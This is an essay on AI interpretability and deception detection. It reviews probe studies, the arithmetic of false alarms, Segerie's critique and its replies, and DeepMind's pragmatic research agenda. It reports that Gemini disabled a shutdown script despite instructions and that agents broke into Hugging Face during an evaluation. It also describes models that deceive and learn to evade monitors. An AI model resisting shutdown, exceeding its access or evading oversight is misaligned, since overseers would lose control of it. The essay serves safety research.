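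Only the first two links are about neural networks. The third depends on how often deception occurs, and the last two depend on companies. Cooney and colleagues wrote out a similar argument for lie detectors, with separate boxes for claims, evidence and assumptions, and marked those that needed more research. Their argument ends with a claim about what a model believes, which suits their purpose, but a theory of impact must also include what people do in response.

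Researchers can look for the second observation today, but the first requires a naturally deceptive model that someone has already caught, and by then it may be late to learn that the probe doesn't work.

**Planted and natural deception.** In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) question whether sleeper agents are deceptive in the relevant sense. They borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened, and a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. The threat model is about AIs that deceive as the poker player does, but a model trained to write bad code on seeing "2024" may be closer to the opossum. A detector that works on one kind of deception might not work on the other.

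To test detectors on strategic deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label, and Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has any. Researchers often get a model to deceive by giving it a part, such as a trading bot that makes an illegal trade and lies to its boss about it. The model may be deceiving someone, or it may be playing along with what it takes to be fiction. When Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from a popular honesty test and asked who had probably written them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. In other cases a prompt seems to change what the model believes. They told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to talk out of this, which looks more like a mistaken belief than a lie. They argue only that there is currently no way to find out whether detectors will fail on strategic deception.

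Cooney and colleagues tried to build better examples by training 13 models, covering seven kinds of hidden behaviour. To check that a model held its hidden belief when it answered, they kept only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed that belief. One model believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies having any idea of the user's gender when asked. The team then compared how well detectors caught these models and ordinary models prompted to lie. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Random guessing would score 0.5.

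| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed honesty and deception | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The second detector is the most similar to the 2024 probe, and it performed best of the three. It scored 0.85 when the team produced the same gender secret with a prompt instead of training, so the training itself seems to have weakened the detector. A language model that read the suspect models' written reasoning did better than all three detectors, at 0.82, but partly because the team had chosen examples in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

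This study tests the first link only indirectly, because its detectors looked for lies while the 2024 probe predicted a switch in behaviour, and the models in both studies were artificial. But the first link requires a signal to keep working when the source of the deception changes, and in this study the detectors lost most of their accuracy after a change of that sort. It would be optimistic to expect a smaller loss in moving from planted to natural deception.

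Researchers can get somewhat closer to natural cases. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests probes on Chinese models that give false answers on censored topics. The researchers didn't plant these falsehoods, which removes one source of artificiality. But censorship is still imposed on a model, and a model that repeats an official line needn't have any goal of its own.

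**Other models and other kinds of deception.** The evidence on the second link is more encouraging in one respect. Cooney and colleagues tested their detectors on 31 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt had asked for the lies, all the detectors tended to do better on more capable models. This should somewhat reassure anyone who expected probes to fail simply because models were becoming more capable, although the team hasn't shown the same trend for lies that models were trained to tell.

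Probes have more trouble transferring between kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard probe, trained by telling a model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, on ten sets of replies. The probe scored an AUROC of 0.984 on one set in which a prompt had told the model to lie, but 0.374, worse than chance, on a set in which the model lied under pressure about facts it knew. Its average across the ten sets was 0.689. The best single replacement raised the average to 0.721, and picking the best probe for each set after seeing the results raised it to 0.797.

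A probe trained on examples from the same set it was tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the information was there to be found. The standard probe lacked examples of the right kind of lie, and a company worried about an undiscovered deceptive model doesn't have those. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to define their threat model first and choose a probe to match, which is a good reason to begin the written chain with the threat model.

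Other papers report similar limits. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes a probe trained on role-played deception and restricted to selected components of the model's activity. The restriction raised its AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on false reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. The experiments used a single small model. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports failures when eight earlier probes were re-tested on models playing characters with false beliefs. It also notes that developers often present a probe as a deception detector when its training data makes it a lie detector. This matters here because the coding model in the threat model can do all its damage without making a false statement.

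Researchers can also plan to look for the observation that would refute this link. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on one kind of lie and scores them on three others to see whether they detect lying in general. This test is hard to run in full, as only one of the paper's four models had examples of all three other kinds.

### False alarms and the people who read them

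The third link is the easiest to miss, because a detector can sound excellent while nearly all its alarms are false. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a probe catches 95 percent of deceptive cases, raises a false alarm on 1 percent of honest ones, and that one case in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million cases, 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 95 of them. The other 999,900 are honest, and 1 percent of those is 9,999. Staff therefore receive 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real:

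95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.009, or about 0.9 percent.

A better detection rate would hardly help, because about 99 percent of the alarms would be false even if the probe caught every deceptive case. To make half the alarms real, its developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in a hundred to roughly one in ten thousand. The company also couldn't rely on a rise in the total number of alarms, because an honest model would set off the probe on 1 percent of requests and the deceptive one on about 1.01 percent.

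A second check could make this workable. If staff pass every alarm to another monitor with the same two error rates, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. But this estimate holds only if the two monitors fail independently.

An AUROC or a balanced accuracy doesn't provide any of these figures. Balanced accuracy gives deceptive and honest cases equal weight however rare the deceptive ones are, so it is useful for comparing detectors but not for predicting how many alarms will be real. Results also depend on how developers set the threshold. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies with 1 percent false alarms. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code had set the threshold using scores for single tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, instead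 of the average score for each reply. With the threshold corrected, detection fell to 73.2 percent, so a chain that used the original figure would have overstated how much deception the probe catches.

The fourth link depends on the people receiving the alarms. It failed in a recent case even though the monitoring tool worked, though that tool was a security monitor and not a deception probe. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June 2026 to suspicious activity by its AI agents during an evaluation. The staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop it. The following month, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

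OpenAI has since changed its procedure. CyberScoop reports that staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem and that unresolved problems will pause the work automatically. This makes the fourth link depend less on one person's judgement and more on the third link. A company can tolerate automatic pauses if alarms are rare and usually real, but thousands of false alarms would put it under great pressure to raise the threshold or turn the rule off.

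The first link also affects the fourth. Smith and colleagues point out that a company needs evidence that a detector works before it takes a costly step such as pausing a deployment, particularly if nobody has seen the model do anything wrong. As long as nobody can test detectors on genuine strategic deception, a manager who wants to ignore an alarm has a respectable reason for ignoring it.

The fifth link has the least evidence. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any models to evade their detectors, and they consider this an important next step. Until someone does, we have little basis for saying how well a probe would work if a company kept retraining a model until the alarms stopped. No experiment on probes could show whether a rival releases something similar.

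### Putting numbers on the chain

A confidence for each link can be a word such as "likely", but numbers show more clearly how the doubts add up. The probability that the whole chain holds is a product:

P(chain) = P(link 1) × P(link 2, given link 1) × P(link 3, given links 1 and 2) × …

and so on to the last link. Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, meaning that it assumes the earlier links have held. This matters because the links affect one another. Someone estimating the fourth link should picture a probe that people have already shown to work on natural deception and whose alarms are often real. A company is much more likely to act on that probe than on the one that exists now.

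If each of the five links gets a probability of 0.8, which most people would call fairly confident, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Weiss made the same point with a fifteen-step job-training example. If a reader of the later studies lowers the first link to 0.3 and the second to 0.5 and leaves the other three at 0.8, the product falls to about 0.08.

These numbers are unmeasured judgements, and multiplying them doesn't make them more accurate. They also depend on how someone divides up the chain. The EA Forum page warns against combining several major outcomes in one step, such as a government introducing and enforcing a regulation, because a single confidence then covers two separate doubts. Too many steps can also mislead. A person who habitually writes 0.8 can make any project look hopeless by splitting it into twenty links, so it helps to check whether each new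 link contains a doubt that the others don't cover. The product also treats every link as either holding or failing, but a probe might work on some natural deception and miss the rest. The chain would then still reduce the risk, but by less than its author hoped.

Probability estimates for each claim are mainly useful for finding out where people disagree. Two colleagues might both give the whole chain about a one-in-three chance of holding, one because she doubts that the probe will transfer to new models and the other because he doubts that the company will listen. She should run experiments on new models, and he should talk to whoever approves releases.

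Researchers often respond to a low figure by pointing out that there are other routes. Suppose there are three, each with a 0.2 chance of working. If they're independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49.

But auditing, regulation and trust between rivals all need a tool that can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Suppose there's a 0.4 chance of getting such a tool, and that each route then succeeds half the time, independently of the others. Each route on its own still has a chance of 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, exactly as before. The chance that at least one works is now

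0.4 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.35.

Looking at the routes one at a time would not reveal the difference between the two cases, which grows with the number of routes. Ten independent routes at 0.2 would give an overall chance of about 0.89, but ten that share the tool cannot exceed 0.4. Sharing the tool also changes what is worth working on. Adding a fourth route that needs the same tool raises the overall chance from 0.35 to 0.375, whereas raising the chance of getting the tool from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the overall chance to about 0.44.

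## Attacking the chain: the 2023 critique of interpretability's theories of impact

People who write a chain have usually already accepted its assumptions, so it helps to show the finished chain to someone who hasn't. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie took on this role for the whole field of interpretability in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, posted on 17 August 2023. He taught interpretability on AI safety courses and had directed students towards it, too many in his later view. After one of his talks, someone asked him what the point of the work was. He went through some of the field's best-known results and found few that satisfied him, though he admits this was a feeling and not yet an argument.

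Segerie began with the arguments in Nanda's longlist, which he answers entry by entry in an appendix, and then criticized ideas from other sources. Nanda gave him feedback on the post. Segerie says he deliberately overstated his claims so that readers would dispute particular points, and several researchers whose work he had discussed did so in the comments.

### The gaps Segerie found

Segerie's most frequent objection is that an easier method exists. He answers 20 routes to impact and uses the phrase "Not the most direct way" against six of them: auditing, cooperation between developers, evidence that could bring about a slowdown, better human feedback, industry norms, and the first of the two changes in research culture. His answers on regulation and the second cultural change refer back to two of these, so the objection covers eight routes.

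He usually names a method he prefers to interpretability. He writes that people already audit models by making them talk, and that interpretability hadn't helped anyone find jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. For cooperation, he recommends governance work. For industry norms, he recommends "Evals, evals, evals", meaning tests of what a model can and will do, and cites a paper that lists 50 practices for AI companies without mentioning interpretability.

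Other objections concern how far current methods are from the sufficiency threshold. In one well-known study, researchers traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, comes to prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word of a sentence. Segerie estimates that a video explaining the full circuit would last three hours, and the explanation still wouldn't cover why the model was considering those two names. In another study, on a model with only two layers, researchers refined their explanation four times, after which it recovered 86 percent of the loss, the score for how well the model predicts text.

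Nanda's entries give no threshold to compare these results with, but Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, proposed one in a comment. He thought reverse-engineering would have to explain almost any randomly chosen part of a model so well that an AI rebuilt to that standard would perform like one trained with 90 percent of the original computing power. If the full explanation were a thousand times shorter than the model, he estimated, a model with a trillion parameters would need about a billion bits. At 10 bits per word, that is 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. An explanation of how an image model detects curves accounted for about half of the loss, but would probably score well below 10 percent by his measure. His threshold applies to full reverse-engineering, and he thought looser, top-down methods could be useful without that level of success.

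Segerie also asks what reverse-engineering GPT-4 would produce. If the result is a version of GPT-4 in readable code, he thinks it would be dangerous, because people could then improve each module separately. If it is an explanation in everyday language, nobody has decided whether to explain each word, sentence or paragraph. If it is a map of the model's abilities that includes hacking, an ordinary test would have found that ability too.

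Segerie attacks "Microscope AI" in a similar way, by asking what kind of knowledge people would extract from the model. Some of it is already on the internet, so a search would do. Some takes experiments or active thinking to discover, so the system would have to be an agent, which Microscope AI was meant to avoid. The rest is hidden in patterns across the training data, and he doubts that a system could discover anything deep there by passive learning unless it was already dangerously capable. This reasoning is "fuzzy", as he says, but it shows that the entry needs an example of useful knowledge in the last group.

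Some of his objections are to vague terms. "Informed oversight" depends on checking that a system is actually aligned, and he finds it unclear what that check would involve. The entry on evidence for threat models depends on recognising a real case of a hidden goal. AI systems already bluff at poker, so he doesn't know which finding would strike non-technical people as new.

Segerie also names some harms that the longlist leaves out. The logit lens is a method for reading a model's provisional prediction from its middle layers. He knew of no oversight system based on it, but engineers had used a very similar method to make models run faster. Interpretability can also mislead its users. A published check found that most methods for highlighting the pixels behind an image classification were generally misleading, and Segerie recalls that after five hours on the mathematics of small language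 models, he overestimated how much he understood. He worries too that companies use safety research to make their other work look legitimate.

These gaps need different fixes. An author can fix a vague term or an undefined end state by rewriting the chain, but only more research can bring a method closer to its threshold. Even if the chain holds, an easier alternative may be a good reason to work on something else. It makes sense to define the end state first, since nobody can judge whether another method is more direct without knowing what it is supposed to achieve.

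### What "not the most direct way" establishes

When the objection is right, a step doesn't depend on the research, and the next researcher or grant might do more good elsewhere. The route could still work. Segerie concedes that the slowdown is a good theory of change, but adds that interpretability isn't the only way to show that a model is deceptive.

The comparison is also fair only if both methods reach the same step. Behavioural tests are a more direct basis for an industry norm if the threat is a model that will help anyone build a weapon when asked. But they can't provide the assurance the norm was meant to give if the threat is a deceptively aligned model that behaves well in tests. Segerie's shortest answer, on norms, is therefore convincing or irrelevant depending on the threat model, which neither he nor Nanda specifies there.

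An interpretability method can be worth adding to behavioural tests even if it catches fewer dangerous models than they do. Suppose that the tests catch 80 out of 100 dangerous models and the interpretability method catches 30. Someone who can use only one should choose the tests. But if the tests are already in use, the value of adding the method depends on how many of its 30 the tests missed, which could be any number from 0 to 20. That number can't be worked out from a ranking of the two methods by directness.

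The opportunity cost of interpretability research also depends on what the researchers would otherwise do. Segerie reports that 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of a June 2023 course run by ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were on interpretability. The course's organiser replied that the projects were meant to give people engineering practice, and described choosing interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety research. If people who would otherwise work in finance leave interpretability, other safety research may get no extra help. Segerie's point is stronger for established researchers at large AI companies, where he thinks the opportunity costs can be especially high.

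The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns against applying this test to everything. Work on a model's internals has overhead that methods treating the model as a black box avoid. If reviewers always compare the two, the research that survives will be whatever beat the black-box methods, not necessarily what produced understanding. That is a fair complaint about exploratory work, but someone proposing a monitor for a company to use next year should expect the comparison.

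### Enumerative safety

Segerie was most confident in his post's critique of enumerative safety, the idea of declaring a model safe by checking its features one by one. Written as a chain, this idea needs three bridging assumptions: the list of features is complete, people can tell from a feature whether it is dangerous, and a model made of harmless features is harmless.

Segerie doubts all three, but his main target is the judgement about individual features. A feature that responds to pictures of guns could belong to a model that would use a gun or to one that warns people about guns, since both need to recognise them. The danger depends on what the rest of the model does once the feature is active, and the list doesn't include that. A model also needs some representation of lying to refuse to lie or to recognise that someone else is lying. An auditor who removed every worrying feature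 would make the model less capable and learn little about whether the original was dangerous.

A list of harmless features doesn't establish that a model is safe either. Segerie's example is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which probably draws on features for the date and time, location and what the user currently needs. Each has good uses in an ordinary assistant, and an auditor checking them one by one would pass them all. Together, though, they could also help a deceptive model work out whether it is in a test or in real use. He compares features to atoms, which tell us little about whether the molecules they form are poisonous.

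Part of the danger can lie outside the network. Segerie borrows the example of a system that follows a recipe from a book. A complete list of the system's features would include the ability to read and follow instructions, but not the recipe itself.

The natural repair is to check combinations of features as well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has a million features. The number of pairs is

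1,000,000 × 999,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 5 × 10¹¹,

and the number of triples is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. At a million checks a second, the triples alone would take more than 5,000 years, and there is no reason for dangerous combinations to stop at three.

The list is hard to complete because of *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. An auditor therefore can't go neuron by neuron and would have to consider sets of neurons, and even 300 neurons form about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets. Sparse autoencoders avoid that search by learning a dictionary of features. Even if they worked perfectly and supplied a complete list, the other two assumptions would be as doubtful as before. Segerie also points out that researchers had already built tools that automatically label neurons in image models, and that this hadn't changed how anyone makes those models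 more reliable.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, disputed this in a public debate with Segerie on 23 September 2023. The transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), shows them agreeing more than their positions suggest. Bushnaq said most published interpretability was very bad. He didn't expect to find a "lying component" either, because a model could lie using the same social skills it uses for anything else. But he thought researchers were looking at the wrong units. Someone with a record of every transistor in a laptop would make no progress by asking which transistors belong to the web browser. They would first have to translate the record into program code, where the browser and the operating system are largely separate and each function makes sense by itself.

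His reason for expecting such a translation to exist comes from statistics. A curve with as many adjustable numbers as there are data points can pass through every point and still be useless for predicting new ones. Statisticians therefore penalise extra parameters, for example with the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of data points and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. A lower score is better. Neural networks do much better on new data than their enormous k would suggest.

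Bushnaq attributes this to the many parameter settings that give a network the same behaviour. For example, if a model predicts y = a × b × x and the data require a × b to equal 6, then 2 and 3 fit perfectly, as do 1 and 6 and every other pair whose product is 6. The model has two parameters but is only as complex as a model with one. *Singular learning theory* adjusts the criterion to account for this, and Bushnaq takes it to show that trained networks are far simpler than their size suggests. He concludes that there must be a much shorter description of what they do, and bets that it will look like an algorithm people can read.

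Segerie called this probably one of the best arguments for the feasibility of interpretability he had heard, but pointed out that a short description might still be incomprehensible to humans. A reader of the transcript added that a network with a trillion parameters might reduce to the equivalent of 100 million, still far too many for anyone to follow. A better unit also doesn't solve the problem of judging the parts. Segerie observed that a readable function for recognising guns could be used for attack or self-defence, just like the feature.

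Bushnaq wants researchers to study the insides of AI systems until they understand what a goal is in mathematical terms, so that they can eventually write one that doesn't end in disaster. This theory of impact doesn't need a list of safe parts, so his reply defends interpretability by giving up enumerative safety.

Dmitry Vaintrob does much the same in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* (2025). He agrees that understanding every neuron in a model is neither likely nor desirable, but doubts that safety requires it. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand without tracking the vibrations in its steel, because small-scale details affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities such as heat and strain. If networks have a similar separation of scales, deception would be a large-scale behaviour. Only a few such behaviours might be active as the model produces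 each word, and a monitor could check them with little computation.

This addresses the problem of combinations, because if small features could do harm only through a few large behaviours, nobody would need to check triples of them. Vaintrob offers it as a "plausible myth" and gives none of his stories even a 50 percent chance of being right. He argues that a plausible story is enough to refute a blanket critique. Such a critique is right only if interpretability fails to help in the vast majority of possible futures, which is false if even one assumption under which it helps has a reasonable chance of being true. The reasoning is sound, but Segerie had already accepted Vaintrob's conclusion that some fundamental interpretability research is needed, writing that the number of people doing it should probably not be zero. They disagree about how much of it there should be, and settling that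 requires estimating how likely the stories are, not just showing that they are plausible.

### Auditing for deception and Hubinger's eight levels

Segerie asks how looking at random bits of a model, as Nanda's entry suggested, would reveal deception. Finding the circuit that chooses between "Mary" and "John", for example, would teach researchers nothing about deception. He then considers a more generous reading, in which researchers look for circuits related to deception or to modelling other people, but doubts that even searching every circuit would be enough.

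He used Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, which sets out eight levels of ability, to show how far away success was.

| Level | What researchers could do | Does it work on a deceptive model? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain individual parts of a trained model | No guarantee |
| 2 | Explain how training produced those parts | No guarantee |
| 3 | Train a model on their tools' readings of particular parts without making the readings false | No guarantee |
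| 4 | Establish whether a property exists anywhere in the model | No |
| 5 | Explain how training produced such a property | No |
| 6 | Train on readings of the whole model without making them false | No, but it might prevent deception |
| 7 | Detect deception as it develops | Yes |
| 8 | Train the deception away | Yes |

The large step is from level 3 to level 4. At the lower levels, a researcher can choose a part of the model that is easy to understand and explain it. From level 4 upwards, the claim is about the whole model, for example that no part of it is deceptive, so one unexplained part leaves the claim in doubt. Levels 4 to 6 also assume that the model isn't trying to evade the tools. This makes the tools awkward to use against deception, because a developer with level 4 tools can't tell whether that assumption holds.

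Segerie wrote that the field had reached only level 2 and had already met negative results at level 4, while only levels 7 and 8 offered some means of combating deception. Hubinger's text broadly supports this assessment. He considered any level that is robust to deceptive models extremely difficult, since such a model could adopt a policy as simple as rarely thinking about deception. On a strict reading, level 2 overstated the field's progress, because Hubinger described completing level 1 as a monumental undertaking. For simplicity, his diagram treated each level as either reached or not, but he expected researchers to solve parts of different levels in different orders. "Level 2" is therefore a rough description of where results had appeared.

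Segerie's summary leaves out Hubinger's discussion of level 6, which he calls the tipping point at which he would start to believe that a solution to alignment was solidly within reach. Tools at this level can't find deception in a model that is hiding it, but developers could use them earlier to keep an honest model from acquiring something that deception requires, such as the ability to plan far ahead. Hubinger calls this *precursor checking*. It fails if deception can arise without the precursor, and he notes that a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself and so behave as if it had a long one. Level 6 was also a long way from level 2 in 2023. Even so, a reviewer who reports that level 7 or 8 is needed leaves out the route that Hubinger found most promising.

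The scale also sets a stricter test than Nanda's entry, which didn't specify how reliable detection had to be, because levels 7 and 8 describe tools that always work. Hubinger allows that level 1 work could reveal deception by luck, if the deception lay in a part of the model that researchers understood. Segerie's argument therefore refutes a theory of impact in which the audit certifies a model, but not one in which the audit sometimes turns up a reason to stop.

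Segerie quotes another argument from Hubinger that threatens both versions. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power doesn't need a plan for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot doesn't need a plan for being in a jungle. The model may behave well simply because good behaviour generally benefits it while someone is watching. Even an auditor who could read its current thoughts perfectly would find no deceptive ones, because it isn't having any, but the model might act very differently if an opportunity arose.

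Vaintrob answers a more general version of the pessimism. He accepts that a network has enough capacity to hide deception so well that no method could find it, but doubts that ordinary training produces such networks. Mathematicians know they can't prove such properties for programs in general, yet programmers do verify important pieces of real software. The comparison only partly supports his case, because programmers can write software to be easy to check, whereas nobody writes a network's parameters.

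Hubinger replied in a comment on the post. He did not dispute Segerie's account of how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability, but objected that Segerie had not quoted his view that other methods are even harder. Segerie's main alternative was to monitor a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Segerie expected the first AI systems with human-level abilities to need written reasoning for any plan complex enough to be catastrophic, and thought it much easier to read than neural activity. Hubinger doubted that a deceptive model would write its deception down legibly. He also asked what developers would do if it did, since training the model not to write such things could just teach it to hide them better.

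The alternative therefore also depends on a bridging assumption, that dangerous reasoning will appear in readable text. Segerie put the chance of this at about 60 percent, and reports that the researcher who proposed the hypothesis put it at 20 percent. If the lower estimate is right, monitoring the text looks much less like the easy option. In his reply, Hubinger hopes that interpretability could let developers select directly for the kinds of thinking they want. But training against an interpretability tool can also teach a model to evade it, which is why his own scale puts robust tools so high.

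Both methods could also be inadequate. Nanda later came to this view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, where he criticises an "isolated demand for rigor" among people who saw the flaws in behavioural tests and concluded that interpretability must be the answer. The same fault can occur in reverse, as when Segerie expects something close to a guarantee from interpretability but recommends reading the chain of thought based on a 60 percent hunch.

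### A reply that changes the end state

Segerie singled out the interpretability work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI and asked for a written plan of what the companies expected it to achieve. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied, speaking only for himself. He sees the work mainly as a bet on creating new "affordances", abilities that people can later use to build alignment techniques, and he doesn't try hard to trace today's projects to a final use.

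Shah gave two examples of how researchers could use a tool that reports what topics a model is thinking about. The first involves a proposal for supervising capable models in which two AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. The tool would let each debater criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments, although Shah wasn't sure how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination. Researchers could also use the tool after an alarming incident, to find out whether the model had deceived anyone or had only lacked a relevant fact.

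This reply changes the end state from a certified model to a useful tool, which lowers the sufficiency threshold. But almost all projects create some new ability, so the theory could be used to justify any of them. Shah partly avoids this problem because his view rules out some work. He had become less excited about tracing more circuits by hand with established techniques, since this no longer seemed to extend what the field could do. He was keener on projects with a practical task, such as fixing a fault in a model, because researchers who have misunderstood the model will fail at the task.

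Segerie had argued that interpretability could speed up the development of dangerous AI, and that training against a tool teaches a model to fool it. Shah also thought that both objections applied to any technique for building aligned models, and wished Segerie had called his post an argument against the theories of impact of alignment in general. Segerie largely agreed, replying that he considered most alignment work less important than governance and had chosen interpretability as a narrower target to practise his writing on. A reader choosing between two alignment projects couldn't have known from the post that these objections weren't meant to favour either.

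### Tests to reuse, and how hostile review goes wrong

A reviewer can put several of Segerie's questions to any theory of impact:

1. What would exist if the work succeeded, described so exactly that two people would agree on whether they had it?
2. For each key term, what is an example that looks similar but doesn't count?
3. If the argument goes from the parts of a system to the whole, what could the parts do together that none does alone?
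4. Must the method find some cases or rule out all of them, and what has it managed so far?
5. Which other method reaches the same step under the same threat model, and what would this one add to it?
6. Who else could use the result, and what would they do with it?
7. Would the objection count equally against the method that the reviewer prefers?

Segerie didn't ask himself the last question often enough, and the replies from Hubinger and Shah both depend on it.

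Segerie admits that some of the ideas he criticises in his post "are not supported by anyone", and says he included them to explain the difficulties. That can be useful for teaching, but a reader who sees many refuted theories may think less of the field even if nobody in it held them. A reviewer can avoid this by attaching a name and a quotation to each position, which also protects against mistaken accusations of attacking a straw man. Richard Ngo, who objected to this whole way of judging new science, cited Segerie's complaint about looking at random bits of a model as an example of a straw man, but those words came from Nanda's entry.

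A reviewer can also test a claim about what a field will do against its record. Nanda's list included the possibility that interpretability may one day help predict how models change as they grow. Segerie answered that researchers had so far used it only to explain phenomena they had already discovered by other means, and asked for counterexamples. One commenter pointed out that nobody claims today's tools can predict future systems. The record is still relevant, because a field that has never predicted anything gives less reason to expect that it will. A reviewer should therefore lower the link's probability without treating the claim as refuted.

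The hardest habit to avoid is treating "I don't see how" as an argument. Segerie writes that he doesn't see how anyone would use interpretability to audit GPT-4. Ngo replied that nobody sees how to do a thing until somebody invents a technique for it. That is true, but the same reply could defend any proposal. The objection helps the author only when the reviewer says which step is missing. For example, a reviewer could point out that a feature would be active both in a model that lies and in one that recognises lies, and ask how to tell them apart. The proposal relies on the bridging assumption that this is possible, which somebody could design an experiment to test.

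## Turning the links into tests

To test a link, a researcher first works out what an experiment would show if the link held and what it would show if it didn't. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained how it tries to do this, and why it changed direction, in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (December 2025). The team had spent years on ambitious reverse-engineering and had found it easy to fool itself about its progress.

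### From a theory of impact to a task

The team works toward a *North Star*, an intermediate goal that would leave people better prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Because a North Star usually concerns future models, the team tracks progress toward it with a proxy task that gives an objective result on today's models.

The table gives three of the team's examples. The last column adds a bridging assumption that would remain even if researchers succeeded at the task.

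| Theory of impact | North Star | Proxy task | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can evaluate how well aligned future models are | Stop models acting differently when tested | Find a current model that acts differently when it recognises a test, and suppress the difference | The intervention worked by removing the recognition and had no other effect on behaviour |
| Developers can catch an AI that schemes against them | Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Give a model a hidden goal and ask researchers who don't know it to find it | The same methods would find a goal that nobody planted |
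| Developers can control what further training teaches a model | Keep that control when they can't remove a misleading cue from the data | Train on data in which every example has such a cue, and stop the model learning it without changing the data | Real cues, such as hints that the model is in training, behave like the artificial one |

The DeepMind team judges a proxy task by whether success would make you believe you had made progress on the North Star. Anthropic's 2025 hidden-goal exercise only partly meets this standard. Its investigators had access to training data in which a small share of the documents were obviously suspicious, and some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. The DeepMind team thinks the exercise taught the field something, but doubts that such a search would work in a real case.

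Some arithmetic shows what the criterion requires. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a team gives its method a 0.3 chance of helping with the North Star. If a helpful method would pass the proxy task 80 percent of the time and an unhelpful one 20 percent of the time, then after a pass

P(helps | pass) = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63.

If an unhelpful method would pass 70 percent of the time, the same pass raises the probability only to about 0.33. A failure would lower it to about 0.10 on the first task and 0.22 on the second. The test therefore needs to be one that a helpful method would probably pass and an unhelpful method would probably fail. Researchers often forget to check the second condition.

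Trying the simplest methods first is one way to test whether an alternative method reaches the same step. If a plain instruction in the prompt is enough to pass the task, passing it with a complicated interpretability method is weak evidence that the method is worth having. The team recommends, mainly for speed, starting with prompts, simple probes and the model's written reasoning, and moving to more elaborate methods only when these fail.

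One of the team's own investigations ended at this stage. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and had been warned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. After reading the model's reasoning, the team hypothesised that the cause was unclear instructions rather than self-preservation, because the model couldn't both finish its problems and allow the shutdown, and it was unclear which took priority. If so, a clearer instruction would end the resistance. When the researchers wrote that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not extend beyond Gemini.

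A prediction of this kind can serve as the proxy task for a project that aims at understanding, even one that began out of curiosity. The team asks researchers to state the prediction without interpretability terms. For example, an outsider could test the claim "Strengthening this pattern will make the model blackmail people more often" and find it false. "This feature represents awareness of being tested" is hard to check independently, because the evidence for it comes from the same tools that produced the claim.

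### The beliefs the team called load-bearing

*A pragmatic vision for interpretability* also states the beliefs its advice depends on, which few theories of impact do. One of the two beliefs it names is that the team's main priority is making sure AGI goes well. The team says it would follow roughly the same approach with other long-term goals, although someone who only wants to understand neural networks would have less use for North Stars.

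The other is that its work should pay off within about ten years. The team gives two arguments for this and says either is enough to motivate some of its approach. First, it believes research with regular feedback makes faster progress for the same effort, even if AGI is 20 years away. Second, it considers AGI within two to five years likely enough to give special weight to work that would be useful by then. A reader who is confident that AGI is distant can reject the second argument and still accept the first.

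The team also helpfully names beliefs its argument doesn't depend on. It uses the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case as its main illustration but says its confidence comes from many projects, so a flaw in that case wouldn't refute the approach.

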